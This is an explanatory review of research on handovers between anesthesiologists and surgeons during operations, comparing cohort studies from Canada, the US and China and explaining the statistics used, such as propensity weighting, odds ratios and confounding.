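# Intraoperative handovers of surgeons and anesthesiologists and their effect on patient outcomes

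## Who is replaced during an operation, and why

An intraoperative handover is the transfer of responsibility for a patient from one clinician to another during an operation. Handovers are much more common among anesthesiologists than among surgeons. According to Western News, the news service of Western University in Ontario, most patients are unaware that the anesthesiologist who puts them under may not be the one who wakes them. The replacement is usually rested but has not seen the first hours of the case. Researchers disagree about whether handovers worsen patient outcomes, improve them or have no effect.

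### The people in the room

The surgeon performs the operation. The scrub technician, or in many hospitals a nurse, stands beside the surgeon in a sterile gown, passes the instruments and keeps track of them. The circulating nurse stays outside the sterile area and so can fetch supplies, keep the paperwork and send for blood. Before the surgeon closes the wound, the circulating nurse and the technician count the sponges and needles together so that none are left inside the patient.

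The anesthesiologist is a physician who keeps the patient alive and either unconscious or numb during an operation. The anesthesiologist places the breathing tube, chooses and adjusts the drugs, replaces fluid and blood, and watches the heart and lungs from minute to minute. In the United States, other clinicians often do much of this work under a physician's direction. They include nurse anesthetists, whom the American Society of Anesthesiologists defines as registered nurses who have completed an accredited training program in anesthesia, and residents, who are physicians still in specialist training.

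In Canada one anesthesiologist typically looks after one patient directly. In the US most anesthesia care comes from either a physician working alone or a team led by a physician, according to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Statement on Students Involved in Anesthesia Care*. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* (O’Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues, 2019) describes the team at two Emory University hospitals in Atlanta. An attending, the fully qualified senior doctor responsible for the case, prescribes and directs the anesthetic and may have several patients at once. An in-room provider, either a trainee or an anesthetist, is always with each patient. The attending and the in-room provider can each hand over without the other doing so.

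The word "handover" covers rather different events. When an anesthesiologist in Toronto is replaced, the person who has watched the patient since the start usually leaves the room. At Emory, in Atlanta, a nurse anesthetist who knows the case may well stay when the attending changes. The records show no change of in-room provider in about half of the Emory cases with a change of attending.

### Complete handovers and breaks

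Sun, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality*, distinguish temporary from complete handovers. In a temporary handover, the first anesthesiologist takes a break and returns to finish the case. In a complete handover, the replacement finishes it. Agarwala and Lane-Fall (2017), in *The Evidence Base for Optimal Conduct of Handoffs*, make the same distinction between "shift changes" and "duty relief". They also include the transfer of a patient from the operating room to recovery or intensive care, which is a different subject.

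Hospital records show only who signed in and when, so researchers have to pick a cut-off in minutes to separate breaks from permanent handovers. The Multicenter Perioperative Outcomes Group (MPOG), a US-based consortium that pools anesthesia records, treats a handover as permanent if the outgoing in-room provider is not back within 40 minutes. Saager, Hesler and colleagues (2014), in *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, also used 40 minutes for in-room providers at the Cleveland Clinic. They reasoned that most US breaks last 15 to 30 minutes, and that a returning clinician who already knows the patient is quite different from one who takes on a new case. Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist's *Quality Improvement Initiative Increased Patient Safety and Reduced Adverse Effects During Handovers* (2023), a press release about a study of some 120,000 operations in North Carolina, gives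 a cut-off of 35 minutes.

### Why clinicians hand over

The simplest reason for a handover is that a clinician's shift ends before the operation does. *Enhancing Physician Satisfaction and Patient Safety Through an Artificial Intelligence–Driven Scheduling System* (Sumrall, Oury and Gilly, 2025) includes the roster for attending anesthesiologists at Ochsner Health in New Orleans. At 1:00 p.m., 24 are on duty. Five finish at 2:30 and eleven at 4:00, so a five-hour operation that starts at 1:00 will outlast the shifts of two-thirds of the attendings on duty then.

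Western News lists other reasons: illness, fatigue, working-hour policies and personal commitments. Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist adds that a replacement can bring a fresh perspective to a complex case. Sun and colleagues mention burnout, which handovers may reduce by letting doctors leave at a set hour and plan their lives around work. Saager and colleagues note that duty-hour limits, which cap how long residents may work, have increased the number of handovers in training hospitals. Randomized trials have separately examined whether these limits help patients.

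Hospitals can prevent some handovers. After Ochsner introduced software that searches for the roster that breaks the fewest of about 400 scheduling rules, the share of cases with a change of attending fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. This was a before-and-after comparison at one institution, and most handovers remained.

The research data rarely show why a doctor was replaced. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) reviewed 14 studies in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* and noted that most define a handover simply as a change in personnel. These studies therefore count a doctor who left exhausted after fourteen hours the same way as one who left for a school play, even though only the first handover removes a tired clinician.

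### From 2% of operations to 40%

Sumrall and colleagues report that published rates of anesthesia handover range from 2% to 40% of cases. Ontario, where a replacement anesthesiologist submits a special billing code for taking over a case, is at the bottom of the range. Large US teaching hospitals are at the top. A Chinese hospital that Zhang, Zhou and Li (2025) studied in *Impact of intraoperative anesthesia handover on major adverse cardiovascular events* is also near the top.

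| Study | Operations | What counted as a handover | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Heart surgery, Ontario | Replacement anesthesiologist finished the case | 1.9% |
| Sumrall and colleagues | Ochsner Health, before the new roster | Two attendings signed in | 10.3% |
| O’Reilly-Shah and colleagues | Two Emory hospitals | Attending and in-room provider both changed | 10.9% |
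| O’Reilly-Shah and colleagues | The same cases | Attending changed | 21.3% |
| Saager and colleagues | Noncardiac surgery, Cleveland Clinic | Attending changed | 25% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Elective chest surgery, China | Outgoing anesthesiologist did not return | 33.3% |
| Saager and colleagues | The same Cleveland cases | Attending or in-room provider changed | 39% |
| Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist | Noncardiac surgery of an hour or more | Attending, nurse anesthetist or resident changed | 40.4% |

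Differences in definition seem to explain only part of the spread in reported rates. The best evidence comes from hospitals that counted the same cases in two ways. At Emory, the rate doubles when a change of attending alone counts as a handover. In Cleveland, it rises from 25% to 39% when changes of in-room provider are also counted. The Wake Forest figure may also include some short absences, since Zou and colleagues describe that study's rule as counting any change of attending, however brief. Definitions can therefore change a rate by a factor of about two, but the highest reported rate is twenty times the lowest.

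The remaining variation in handover rates must come largely from how hospitals work. Zhang and colleagues used the strict definition, under which the first anesthesiologist never comes back, and still found a rate of one in three. Sun and colleagues used much the same definition in Ontario and found a rate of 0.8% for lung resections. A loose definition does not guarantee a high rate either. In a US cohort of children's operations tabulated by Zou and colleagues, a change between any two anesthesia clinicians counted as a handover, but the rate was only 6.9%. Short operations don't obviously explain Ontario's low rates, since a third of the heart operations there lasted five hours or more.

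Saager and colleagues point to staffing structure, case duration and scheduling priorities as factors in handovers, and say that handovers are relatively rare in private practice. In Ontario heart surgery, the handover rate rose from 0.7% in 2008 to 2.9% in 2019, while the billing code stayed the same.

### Two costs, and the assumption that they do not matter

Fatigue impairs a clinician's judgment and concentration, but when a colleague takes over, some of what the first clinician knows is not passed on. Philip Jones, an anesthesiologist at Western University, gave Western News an example. He can tell a colleague the drug doses, the blood loss and the patient's medical history, but he may not think to mention that the breathing tube went in only when he moved his finger a certain way. If the tube later slips out, the colleague has to rediscover this while the patient is short of oxygen.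 Zou and colleagues describe the wider problem as a loss of situation awareness, which means knowing the patient's present state, what led to it and what is likely to happen next.

Anesthesiologists long assumed that a handover made little difference to the patient if they did it properly. Jones called this kind of handover "care-neutral", meaning that if all the necessary information was passed on, the patient would be no better off but probably no worse off. A summary in the trade publication OR Manager uses the same term for the belief challenged by a study that linked changes of anesthesia staff to complications. Jones gave up the assumption after he and his colleagues linked complete handovers to more deaths and complications among 313,066 patients in Ontario.

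A "neutral" result can mean that changing clinicians has no important effect, or that the harm to some patients from lost information roughly cancels the benefit to others from a fresher doctor. Readers cannot tell which is true from a study that reports only the average effect. The difference matters for policy because, in the second case, a hospital could improve outcomes by choosing its handovers better.

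### Reading the numbers

Nearly all the evidence comes from hospital records. A few statistical terms recur in it, and one example can explain them. A hypothetical hospital performs 1,000 operations a year, 800 short and 200 long.

| | Patients | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Short operation, no handover | 720 | 72 (10%) |
| Short operation, handover | 80 | 12 (15%) |
| Long operation, no handover | 80 | 24 (30%) |
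| Long operation, handover | 120 | 42 (35%) |

"Bad outcome" here is a **composite outcome** that counts any patient who dies, returns to hospital or has a major complication within 30 days. Each patient counts once, even if all three happen. Researchers use composites because deaths alone are often too few to analyze, but composites give unequal events the same weight. The composite that O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues used counts a urinary tract infection the same as a stroke.

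Across short and long operations combined, 54 of the 200 patients with a handover had a bad outcome (27%), against 96 of the 800 without one (12%), a gap of 15 percentage points. Within short operations the gap is only 5 points, and within long operations it is also 5. The other 10 points are due to **confounding by indication**, because long operations go wrong more often regardless of who is in the room, and handovers happen mostly in long operations. Imbalances in real data are just as large. In the Ontario heart surgery that Sun and colleagues studied, 63% of the operations with a handover lasted five hours or more, against 33% of the others, and emergencies were almost three times as common among operations with a handover.

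**Propensity weighting** is one way to remove such an imbalance. The analyst first estimates each patient's chance of a handover from recorded traits. In this hospital, the relevant trait is the length of the operation, and the chance is 10% for a short one and 60% for a long one. The analyst then weights each patient by 1 divided by the chance of what happened to them, handover or no handover. A patient with a handover counts as ten people if the operation was short (1 ÷ 0.10) and as 1.67 if it was long (1 ÷ 0.60). The 80 short and 120 long operations with a handover become 800 and 200, the hospital's true mix. Weighting the patients without a handover also gives 800 and 200, so the two groups now have the same mix of short and long operations.

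After weighting, 19% of patients with a handover and 14% of those without one have a bad outcome. The difference of 5 percentage points is the **adjusted risk difference**. If the handover causes this difference, there is one extra bad outcome for every 20 handovers.

Many studies report an **odds ratio**. The odds are the number of patients with the event divided by the number without it. If 19% of patients in one group and 14% in the other have the event, the odds are 19/81 and 14/86, and the odds ratio is 1.44. The risk ratio is 19% divided by 14%, or 1.36. For both ratios, 1 means no difference between the groups. When events are common, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, so a reader who takes 1.44 to mean "44% more likely" overstates the effect. When events are rare, the two ratios are nearly equal. A hazard ratio is read in a similar way, but it compares how fast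 events occur over time, such as deaths during the year after surgery.

The **confidence interval** shows how far chance alone could have moved the result. The 95% interval around the 5-point difference runs from about −2 to 12. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Because this interval includes zero, the hospital cannot rule out that handovers make no difference. With 100,000 operations and the same rates, the interval would shrink to roughly 4.3 to 5.7.

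That narrower interval would still account only for chance. Weighting balances only recorded traits, and a hospital database may lack one that matters. Suppose an artery tears at three o'clock, the repair takes four hours, and the anesthesiologist's shift ends at five. The record will show a handover and a major complication, but perhaps not that the complication came first.

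## Large cohorts that link anesthesia handover to harm

The largest study of anesthesia handovers covers 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between April 2009 and March 2015. Its results, which Philip Jones and his colleagues published in 2018, suggest about one extra bad outcome for every 15 complete handovers. The researchers had hypothesized that complete handovers would not increase deaths or major complications. Seven other cohorts also link handovers to harm. The estimates vary widely, partly because some researchers measured the effect of each additional handover, while others compared patients who had any handover with those who had none.

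### How Jones and his colleagues found the handovers

Ontario's public insurer covers all of its roughly 14 million residents, so the researchers could follow each patient to any hospital in the province. They studied operations expected to last at least two hours and require at least one night in hospital, including brain, spine, heart, lung and bowel surgery. They counted each patient once. They excluded anyone who had undergone the same type of surgery within the past year, because a second operation is often a repair of the first.

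Jones and his colleagues identified handovers by Ontario's billing code for replacement anesthesiologists. They expected the code to be accurate because a replacement has no other way to get paid for taking over a case. However, they found that one hospital was using it for the care of complicated patients in the recovery room. Counting those patients as handovers would have wrongly made handovers look dangerous, so the researchers excluded the hospital.

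That left 5,941 patients (1.9%) with a complete handover. The bills do not show when during the operation the handover happened or why. They also do not show breaks or whether a trainee who knew the case stayed in the room.

### From a gap of 14.1 points to 6.8

The composite outcome was death, readmission or a major complication within 30 days. Before adjustment, it occurred in 44% of patients with a complete handover and 29% of those without one. But the operations with a complete handover were much longer, averaging 321 minutes compared with 199, and more often urgent (42% compared with 27%). Brain surgery was also nearly three times as common among them.

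Jones and his colleagues used propensity weighting to make the patients who had a handover comparable to those who did not. They estimated each patient's chance of a handover from age, sex, ten chronic illnesses, the length, type and urgency of the operation, the region and type of hospital, and the years since the first anesthesiologist graduated.

| | Complete handover | No handover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
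| Before weighting | 43.5% | 29.4% | 14.1 points |
| After weighting | 35.9% | 29.1% | 6.8 points |

Almost all of the change is in the handover column, because patients without a handover made up 98% of the cohort and so already had nearly the same mix of operations as the whole cohort. In the handover group, long urgent brain operations now count for less and shorter planned operations for more, which lowers the rate of bad outcomes by nearly 8 percentage points. Slightly more than half of the original gap between the groups therefore came from the kinds of operations in which handovers happen.

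The remaining 6.8 percentage points are the adjusted risk difference (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1). Dividing 1 by 0.068 gives 14.7, hence "one extra event per 15 handovers". Across the confidence interval, this ranges from one extra event per 22 handovers to one per 11. These figures assume that the handover caused the whole remaining gap.

They also describe the average patient in the cohort, who is quite unlike the typical patient with a handover. Only 543 women, less than 1% of those who had surgery on the uterus, had a complete handover. After weighting, they counted as about 27,700 people, or roughly 50 each, while a brain surgery patient with a handover counted as around 10 at most. Handovers in short, routine operations are so rare in Ontario that something unusual may have happened in many of them, such as unexpected bleeding that prolonged the operation into the evening. If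 so, weighting magnifies the problem by giving the most unusual cases the most influence.

Jones and colleagues repeated the analysis with ordinary regression and with several ways of handling missing data, and got similar results each time. But all of these methods rely on the same recorded traits.

Within the composite outcome, weighted deaths were 3.9% with a handover and 2.7% without, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (0.5 to 2.0), or about one extra death per 83 handovers. Major complications were 5.8 points more common with a handover (3.6 to 7.9). Readmissions were 1.2 points more common, but the interval ran from −0.3 to 2.7. That result is compatible with either a modest increase or none, so the summary sometimes given, "no effect on readmission", is too strong. Patients with a handover also stayed in hospital 1.2 days longer on average, but they were no more likely to visit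 an emergency department in the 90 days after surgery.

### Could an anesthesiologist cause these complications?

Jones and his colleagues analyzed 16 complications separately. They did not correct for multiple comparisons and called the results exploratory. Six complications were clearly more common after a handover, whereas chance alone might produce one false positive among 16. The first six rows below show those complications, and the last three show complications with no clear difference.

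| Complication within 30 days | Handover | No handover | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major disruption of the wound | 6.4% | 3.5% | 2.9 (1.8 to 4.1) |
| Bleeding | 4.7% | 2.2% | 2.5 (1.4 to 3.6) |
| 48 hours or more on a ventilator | 18.7% | 16.7% | 1.9 (0.2 to 3.6) |
| Unplanned return to the operating room | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.8 (0.6 to 3.0) |
| New dialysis | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) |
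| Pneumonia | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.7 (0.1 to 1.2) |
| Heart attack | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.4 (−0.2 to 0.9) |
| Stroke | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.2 (−0.1 to 0.4) |
| Cardiac arrest or similar emergency | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.04 (−0.2 to 0.2) |

The anesthesiologist manages the patient's breathing, fluids and blood pressure, and mistakes in doing so can lead to some of these complications, including pneumonia, a long time on a ventilator and kidney failure.

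Wound disruption and a return to the operating room are harder to explain. The surgeon closes the wound, and most unplanned second operations deal with a surgical problem such as a leak or a bleeding vessel. The anesthesiologist has some influence on healing. Long operations usually require a second dose of antibiotics, and a replacement who does not know when the first dose was given may give the second one late. The anesthesiologist also keeps the patient warm and treats clotting problems. But if handovers explained the whole difference, lapses in this care would have to nearly double the rate of wound disruption and more than double the rate of return to the operating room, which seems unlikely.

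Difficult surgery may explain at least part of the link between handovers and harm. A torn artery or dense scar tissue can keep a bowel operation going past the end of the anesthesiologist's shift, and also makes bleeding and a failed wound more likely. Adjusting for the length of the operation helps less than it seems to, because it treats this patient as similar to one whose operation was always going to take that long.

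### Counting each handover

Two American teams instead estimated how much the risk rises with each additional handover. Their odds ratios look small beside the Ontario figures, but the two are not directly comparable.

Saager and colleagues analyzed 135,810 adults who had noncardiac surgery at the Cleveland Clinic between 2005 and 2012. They counted every change of attending or in-room provider, except for breaks. Their composite outcome was death in hospital or a serious heart, lung, digestive, urinary, bleeding or infectious complication. This outcome occurred in 8.8% of patients with no handover, 11.6% with one, 14.2% with two, 17.0% with three and 21.2% with four or more.

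Measured differences between patients account for most of this stepwise rise in harm. Patients with four handovers, for example, had much longer operations than patients with none. The unadjusted odds of harm after four or more handovers were 2.8 times those after none. After adjustment for the length and start time of surgery, the diagnosis, the procedure and the patient's general health, each handover multiplied the odds by 1.08 (1.05 to 1.10), which compounds to 1.36 for four handovers. Saager and colleagues estimated that each handover adds 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points to the risk, or one extra patient harmed per 125 to 250 handovers.

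Cleveland patients who had any handover had about 1.7 on average, so the odds ratio of 1.08 per handover converts to roughly 1.14 (1.08^1.7) for any handover. The weighted Ontario percentages give an odds ratio of 1.36 for the composite there. The Cleveland effect is still smaller after this conversion, but the comparison is loose because the Ontario composite includes readmissions and events after discharge.

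The figure of 1.08 also rests on the assumption that the first handover does as much harm as the fourth. Saager and colleagues checked this by matching patients who had a given number of handovers with similar patients who had none. The odds were clearly higher after two, three, and four or more handovers, but not after one. This matters because most affected patients have only one handover.

Changes of attending and changes of in-room provider each had an odds ratio of 1.07. This similarity is a little surprising if lost information causes the harm, since the in-room provider should have more information to lose. Handovers were not linked to harm in operations of less than an hour. The complications that Zou and colleagues tabulate also follow an odd pattern. Each handover raised the odds of bleeding by 19% and of digestive complications by 18%. For lung complications, where one would expect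 anesthesia to matter most, the odds ratio was 1.06, with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.17. The Ontario study, by contrast, found more pneumonia after handovers.

The second team, Hyder and colleagues, published a much smaller study in 2016 of 927 patients who had planned bowel surgery at one teaching hospital between 2006 and 2010. According to the patient-safety organization ECRI (2016), 57% had one attending anesthesiologist, 31% had two and 12% had three or more. Zou and colleagues give an odds ratio of 1.44 (1.09 to 1.91) for death or a major complication as the number of attendings rises, and 1.39 (1.01 to 1.92) as the number of in-room providers rises.

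These are much higher than the Cleveland estimates, but they depend on just 71 patients with a major complication, 7 of whom died. With so few events, a few patients could change the result substantially, and 1.08 is only just outside the first interval and well inside the second. According to ECRI's summary, only one of the 927 patients had a complication during the operation. If handovers do harm patients, the harm mostly shows up days later on the ward, where neither anesthesiologist is likely to connect it with the handover.

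### Heart surgery

In heart surgery, the anesthesiologist helps bring the patient off cardiopulmonary bypass, the machine that does the work of the heart and lungs while the surgeon operates, and this is a bad time to be new to the case. Three cohorts compared heart surgery patients who had a handover with those who had none. Hudson and colleagues published the first in 2015, using records from one Ontario hospital. Sun and colleagues covered all 11 of Ontario's heart surgery centers. *Association of Anesthesiologist Handovers With Short-term Outcomes for Patients Undergoing Cardiac Surgery* (Hannan, Samadashvili and colleagues, 2020) used New York State's registry.

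| Study | Years | Operations | With a handover | Deaths in hospital or within 30 days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hudson and colleagues | 1999–2009 | 14,421 | 6.7% | Odds ratio 1.43 (1.01 to 2.01) |
| Hannan and colleagues | 2010–2016 | 103,102 | 8.5% | Risk ratio 1.15 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Sun and colleagues | 2008–2019 | 102,156 | 1.9% | Hazard ratio 1.89 (1.41 to 2.54) |

Accounts of the Sun study differ on its main result. The meta-analysis by Zou and colleagues uses hazard ratios of 1.50 for death within 30 days and 1.52 for death within a year, while news reports give 1.89 and 1.66. Both pairs are in the paper, and both are adjusted. The higher pair comes from the propensity-weighted analysis, which Sun and colleagues treat as their main one. The lower pair comes from a regression on the unweighted patients, which they ran as a check. Without adjustment, 6.9% of patients with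 a handover died within 30 days, against 2.2% of the others, a ratio of more than three.

After weighting, 4.2% of patients with a handover died within 30 days, compared with 2.2% of those without one. That is about one extra death for every 50 handovers; in the Jones study it was one for every 83. By one year the death rates were 8.0% and 4.9%. Because handovers were rare, Sun and colleagues attributed only 38 deaths within 30 days to them, out of about 2,300 deaths in the whole cohort over 11 years.

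They also tracked disabling outcomes that patients had helped to choose, including severe stroke, new heart failure, new dialysis and admission to long-term care. They found no clear link between handovers and these outcomes, with a hazard ratio of 1.09 (0.79 to 1.49) at 30 days and 0.89 (0.70 to 1.13) at one year. It is hard to see why handovers would nearly double deaths but leave strokes, heart failure and dialysis almost unchanged. Hudson and colleagues did find more strokes after handovers, with an odds ratio of 2.13. They also found fewer heart attacks, but that result could easily be due to chance.

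The timing results are also puzzling, because handovers were associated with more deaths only when the operation had started during regular working hours (hazard ratio for death within 30 days, 2.14). In Medicom's *anesthesiology handover during cardiac surgery associated with increased mortality*, Louise Sun said that daytime cases needing an evening handover are the very long and complicated ones, and that the replacement may be tired from a full day's work, whereas a case that starts overnight goes to someone fresh in the morning. Her point about long, complicated cases describes confounding. Randall Clark, then president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, told the same outlet that most anesthesiologists would not have expected the result, and suggested residual confounding or a problem with the billing codes.

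Sun and colleagues found a higher hazard ratio for handovers during or after bypass (2.25) than for earlier ones (1.73), which fits the idea that this is a bad time for a handover, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. They also had no record of when bypass began, so they counted the last two-thirds of the anesthetic as "during or after". Handovers were linked to deaths at one year only in complex operations, such as a bypass graft combined with valve surgery.

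The New York study covered almost the same number of operations and far more handovers, but found a much smaller effect. Hannan and colleagues reported adjusted death rates of 2.86% with a complete handover and 2.48% without, or about one extra death per 260 handovers. Readmissions were slightly less common after a handover, and the differences in complications and length of stay were too small to matter clinically. The New York interval for deaths ends at 1.31 and the weighted Ontario interval starts at 1.41, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With Sun's regression estimate instead (interval 1.25 to 1.81), the two studies are just about compatible.

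In an editorial that Medicom quotes, Laurent Glance and colleagues suggested that handovers may be safer in the United States because they are more routine there. Practice could well help, but how often handovers happen also affects which patients get one. Where only 2% of heart operations involve a handover, those are likely to be the cases that went badly off schedule, while a rate of 8.5% should include more ordinary shift changes.

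The Ontario count of handovers may also be too low. Sun and colleagues warn that the billing code is less reliable in teaching hospitals where anesthesiologists pool their income, because a replacement there gains little by submitting it. The Hudson study allows a rough check. Its single hospital performed about a seventh of the province's heart operations and had a handover in 6.7% of its own, enough to make the provincial rate almost 1% even if no other hospital had any. The billing records show only 0.7% for 2008. Unless the hospital's rate had dropped sharply by then, replacements were failing to bill for many handovers. Unbilled handovers would not distort the comparison group much because it is so large, but the billed ones may not be representative of all handovers.

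The two Ontario studies are also not fully independent. Sun and colleagues describe the earlier Jones study as one of noncardiac surgery, but about 53,000 of its patients had heart surgery. Those patients were treated in the same province and largely in the same years as the patients in Sun's study, and the researchers identified handovers with the same code. Jones is also an author of both papers. Agreement between the two studies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between Ontario and New York.

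Hudson and colleagues tried to account for operations that go wrong by adjusting for transfusions, a return to bypass and reopening of the chest before the patient left the room, all of which the billing-based studies lacked. This is an advantage if these problems came before the handover, but if they came afterwards, the adjustment removes some of the harm that the researchers were trying to measure.

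### Two hospitals where handovers are routine

The Wake Forest study, by Saha and Segal, covers 121,077 noncardiac operations between 2016 and 2021, 40.4% of which had a handover. Zou and colleagues report that patients with any handover had 1.09 times the odds (1.05 to 1.12) of death within 30 days or a serious complication. This effect is smaller than the rough Cleveland estimate of 1.14 for patients with any handover. The Cleveland figure of 1.08 is for each handover, so it isn't directly comparable.

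The interval is narrow, but an effect this small could still come from a slight, unrecorded imbalance. Saha and Segal found a larger odds ratio, 1.28, for staying in hospital longer than predicted. Such predictions use what the hospital knows about the patient, so those who stayed longer than predicted may have been harmed by the handover or may have been sicker than their records suggested.

Segal told Atrium Health Wake Forest Baptist that the data confirmed the link between handovers and worse outcomes, and that a randomized trial was needed. *Checklist for intraoperative handoffs*, by the anesthesiologists Yaster, Schwartz and Heitmiller, repeats the limits that Saha and Segal stated. The study comes from one hospital and cannot establish causation, and the results for single components of the composite outcome may be fragile. Saha and Segal did not examine whether the risk rises with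 the number of handovers. They also recommended studying whether a hospital's overall handover rate changes how risky each handover is, a question close to the one the New York and Ontario results raise. Their average covers a period when the hospital was introducing a structured handover tool, so it mixes handovers with and without the tool.

The study by Zhang and colleagues is smaller than these, with 6,962 patients, but unusually, the reason for the handovers is known. Peking University First Hospital introduced them in July 2012 to limit anesthesiologists' working hours. When a chest operation looked likely to run past 6 p.m., one senior anesthesiologist handed over to another between 4 and 5 p.m., face to face and without a checklist. All of the operations were planned, so emergencies cannot explain the results.

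Zhang and colleagues matched 2,165 patients who had a complete handover with 2,165 similar patients who had none. Within a week, 10.4% of the patients with a handover and 8.4% of those without had a major cardiovascular event, a risk ratio of 1.24 (1.03 to 1.50) and about one extra event per 49 handovers. Nearly all of the difference was in heart attacks. Heart failure was slightly less common after a handover, and each group had two cardiac deaths. Each group also had 89 lung complications. In chest surgery, the effects of a careless handover might be expected to appear first in the lungs, because the anesthesiologist often has to ventilate one lung while the surgeon works on the other.

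Because the handovers took place at a fixed hour, an operation's starting time affected whether it included one. Zhang and colleagues matched patients on about 30 traits, including the length of the operation, but not on its starting time. A four-hour operation that starts at 8 a.m. ends by noon, before any handover, while one that starts at 2:30 p.m. often involves a handover. To a large extent, the study therefore compares late surgery with early surgery. The hospital did not allow surgeons to hand over, so patients who got a new anesthesiologist at 4:30 p.m. still had their original surgeon, who may have been operating since morning. The extra heart attacks could come from the handover, a tired surgeon or thinner evening staffing, and the matching cannot separate these.

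### What the researchers advise

Jones and his colleagues invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that hospitals should minimize unnecessary handovers until someone shows that the risk has gone away. They estimated that more than 9 million patients a year worldwide would have a complete handover if Ontario's 2015 rate applied everywhere. That figure is only an illustration, since it extends a rate from long operations in one province to every kind of surgery in the world.

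They acknowledged that it is hard to decide which handovers are unnecessary. They wrote that a handover because of fatigue may be reasonable, and left it to future research to find when a tired anesthesiologist becomes more dangerous than a replacement. Hannan and colleagues likewise recommended careful monitoring of unnecessary handovers. Saager and colleagues wanted fewer and more formal handovers, but noted that their results do not establish cause. Sun and colleagues called for standard electronic handover tools and particular caution around the end of bypass.

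Meghan Lane-Fall, in an editorial on the Hyder study that ECRI quotes, thought eliminating handovers was impractical because of regulation and human limits. She preferred to ask how to keep the good parts of handovers and remove the bad ones. After a randomized trial found no harm from handovers, Zhang and colleagues still favored improving them because the anesthesiologists in the trial knew which group each patient was in.

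The precautionary advice is sensible when a handover is only for the clinician's convenience. It is much less clearly sensible when the anesthesiologist has been working since dawn, because the cohort studies did not test the alternative of having that person stay to finish the case. In most operations without a handover, the first anesthesiologist could presumably finish within a normal working day. The adjustments that Zou and colleagues list for these studies do not include how long the outgoing clinician had already worked. If a hospital responded to the Ontario results by keeping its anesthesiologists late, it would create a group of patients that none of these researchers examined separately.

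## Cohorts that found no link, and why the results differ

Four American cohorts, totaling about 237,000 operations, found no clear link between anesthesia handovers and harm. Only the largest conflicts with the studies that did find a link, because the other three are too imprecise to rule out a modest harm of the size reported from Cleveland or Wake Forest.

### The four cohorts

*Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Terekhov, Ehrenfeld and colleagues, 2016) covers 140,754 anesthetics in adult inpatients from 2005 to 2014. The hospital was Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, according to *Improving intraoperative handoffs for ambulatory anesthesia* (Dexter, Osman and Epstein, 2019).

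The Vanderbilt study closely resembles the Cleveland study in design. Both estimated the effect of each additional handover on a composite of death in hospital and serious complications, and adjusted for age, sex, race, general health, diagnosis, procedure, and the start time and length of surgery. Each handover raised the odds of a bad outcome by 8% in Cleveland, while the odds ratio at Vanderbilt was 0.957 (95% interval 0.895 to 1.022), a slight fall that is consistent with no effect. If the true effect were the same at both hospitals, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

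Terekhov and colleagues also analyzed 8,404 operations using outcomes from the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), for which specially trained staff collect data on complications. The odds ratio in this analysis was 0.868 (0.718 to 1.049).

More surprisingly, they found that patients whose anesthesia clinician took a short break had 7% lower odds of a bad outcome (odds ratio 0.933, 0.890 to 0.977). According to Dexter and colleagues, the Vanderbilt team thought that the person giving the break, typically an experienced nurse anesthetist, may have improved the patient's care by reviewing it. Agarwala and Lane-Fall add that a department with enough staff to give breaks also has people free to help in a crisis. The benefit could also be an artifact, because clinicians don't take breaks while a patient is bleeding, so breaks tend to happen in operations that are going well.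 The apparent harm of a handover in Cleveland is about as large as the apparent benefit of a break, and it could be an artifact too.

O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues tested how much the choice of adjustments affects the results by analyzing the same 12,111 Emory operations three times, adjusting for more traits each time.

| Adjusted for | Odds ratio, attending changed | Odds ratio, attending and in-room provider both changed |
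|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.58 (1.41 to 1.77) | 1.89 (1.64 to 2.17) |
| Age, sex and general health | 1.51 (1.35 to 1.70) | 1.76 (1.53 to 2.03) |
| The same, plus length, complexity and evening or weekend start | 1.05 (0.92 to 1.19) | 1.12 (0.96 to 1.31) |

The last three traits explain nearly all of the raw difference, while how sick the patients were before surgery explains very little. O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to both the length and the timing of surgery, but their data mainly support length. Operations with a change of attending averaged 246 minutes, against 131 for the rest. They were slightly less likely to start in the evening or at a weekend (3.2% against 4.4%), so off-hours starts can hardly explain their worse raw outcomes.

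The paper's title claims a "lack of association", which is stronger than the results support. About 13.6% of patients without a complete handover had a bad outcome. At that rate, the interval of 0.96 to 1.31 corresponds to a range from half a percentage point fewer bad outcomes to 3.5 points more. The Wake Forest estimate of 1.09 is well within that interval.

The third cohort consists of children. In *Association between paediatric intraoperative anaesthesia handover and adverse postoperative outcomes*, Kannampallil, Lew and colleagues studied 78,321 operations at an academic center in St. Louis, 5,411 of them with a handover. They used propensity weighting to balance age, sex, race, general health, urgency, start time, length and whether the surgery was major. The odds ratio for death or a major complication within 30 days was 0.92 (0.75 to 1.13). Deaths were so rare that the interval for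 death alone, 0.37 to 1.73, is compatible with either a large decrease or a large increase in the odds of death.

Kannampallil and colleagues see this as preliminary evidence that handovers neither improve nor worsen care. It may be weak evidence about adults in long operations, because half of these anesthetics lasted 76 minutes or less. The Cleveland researchers also found no link in operations under an hour. Anesthesiology News' *OR Handovers, Particularly During Long Surgeries, Increase Post-op Adverse Outcomes* (2018) describes a conference study in which the link was stronger in longer operations and when less experienced clinicians handed over.

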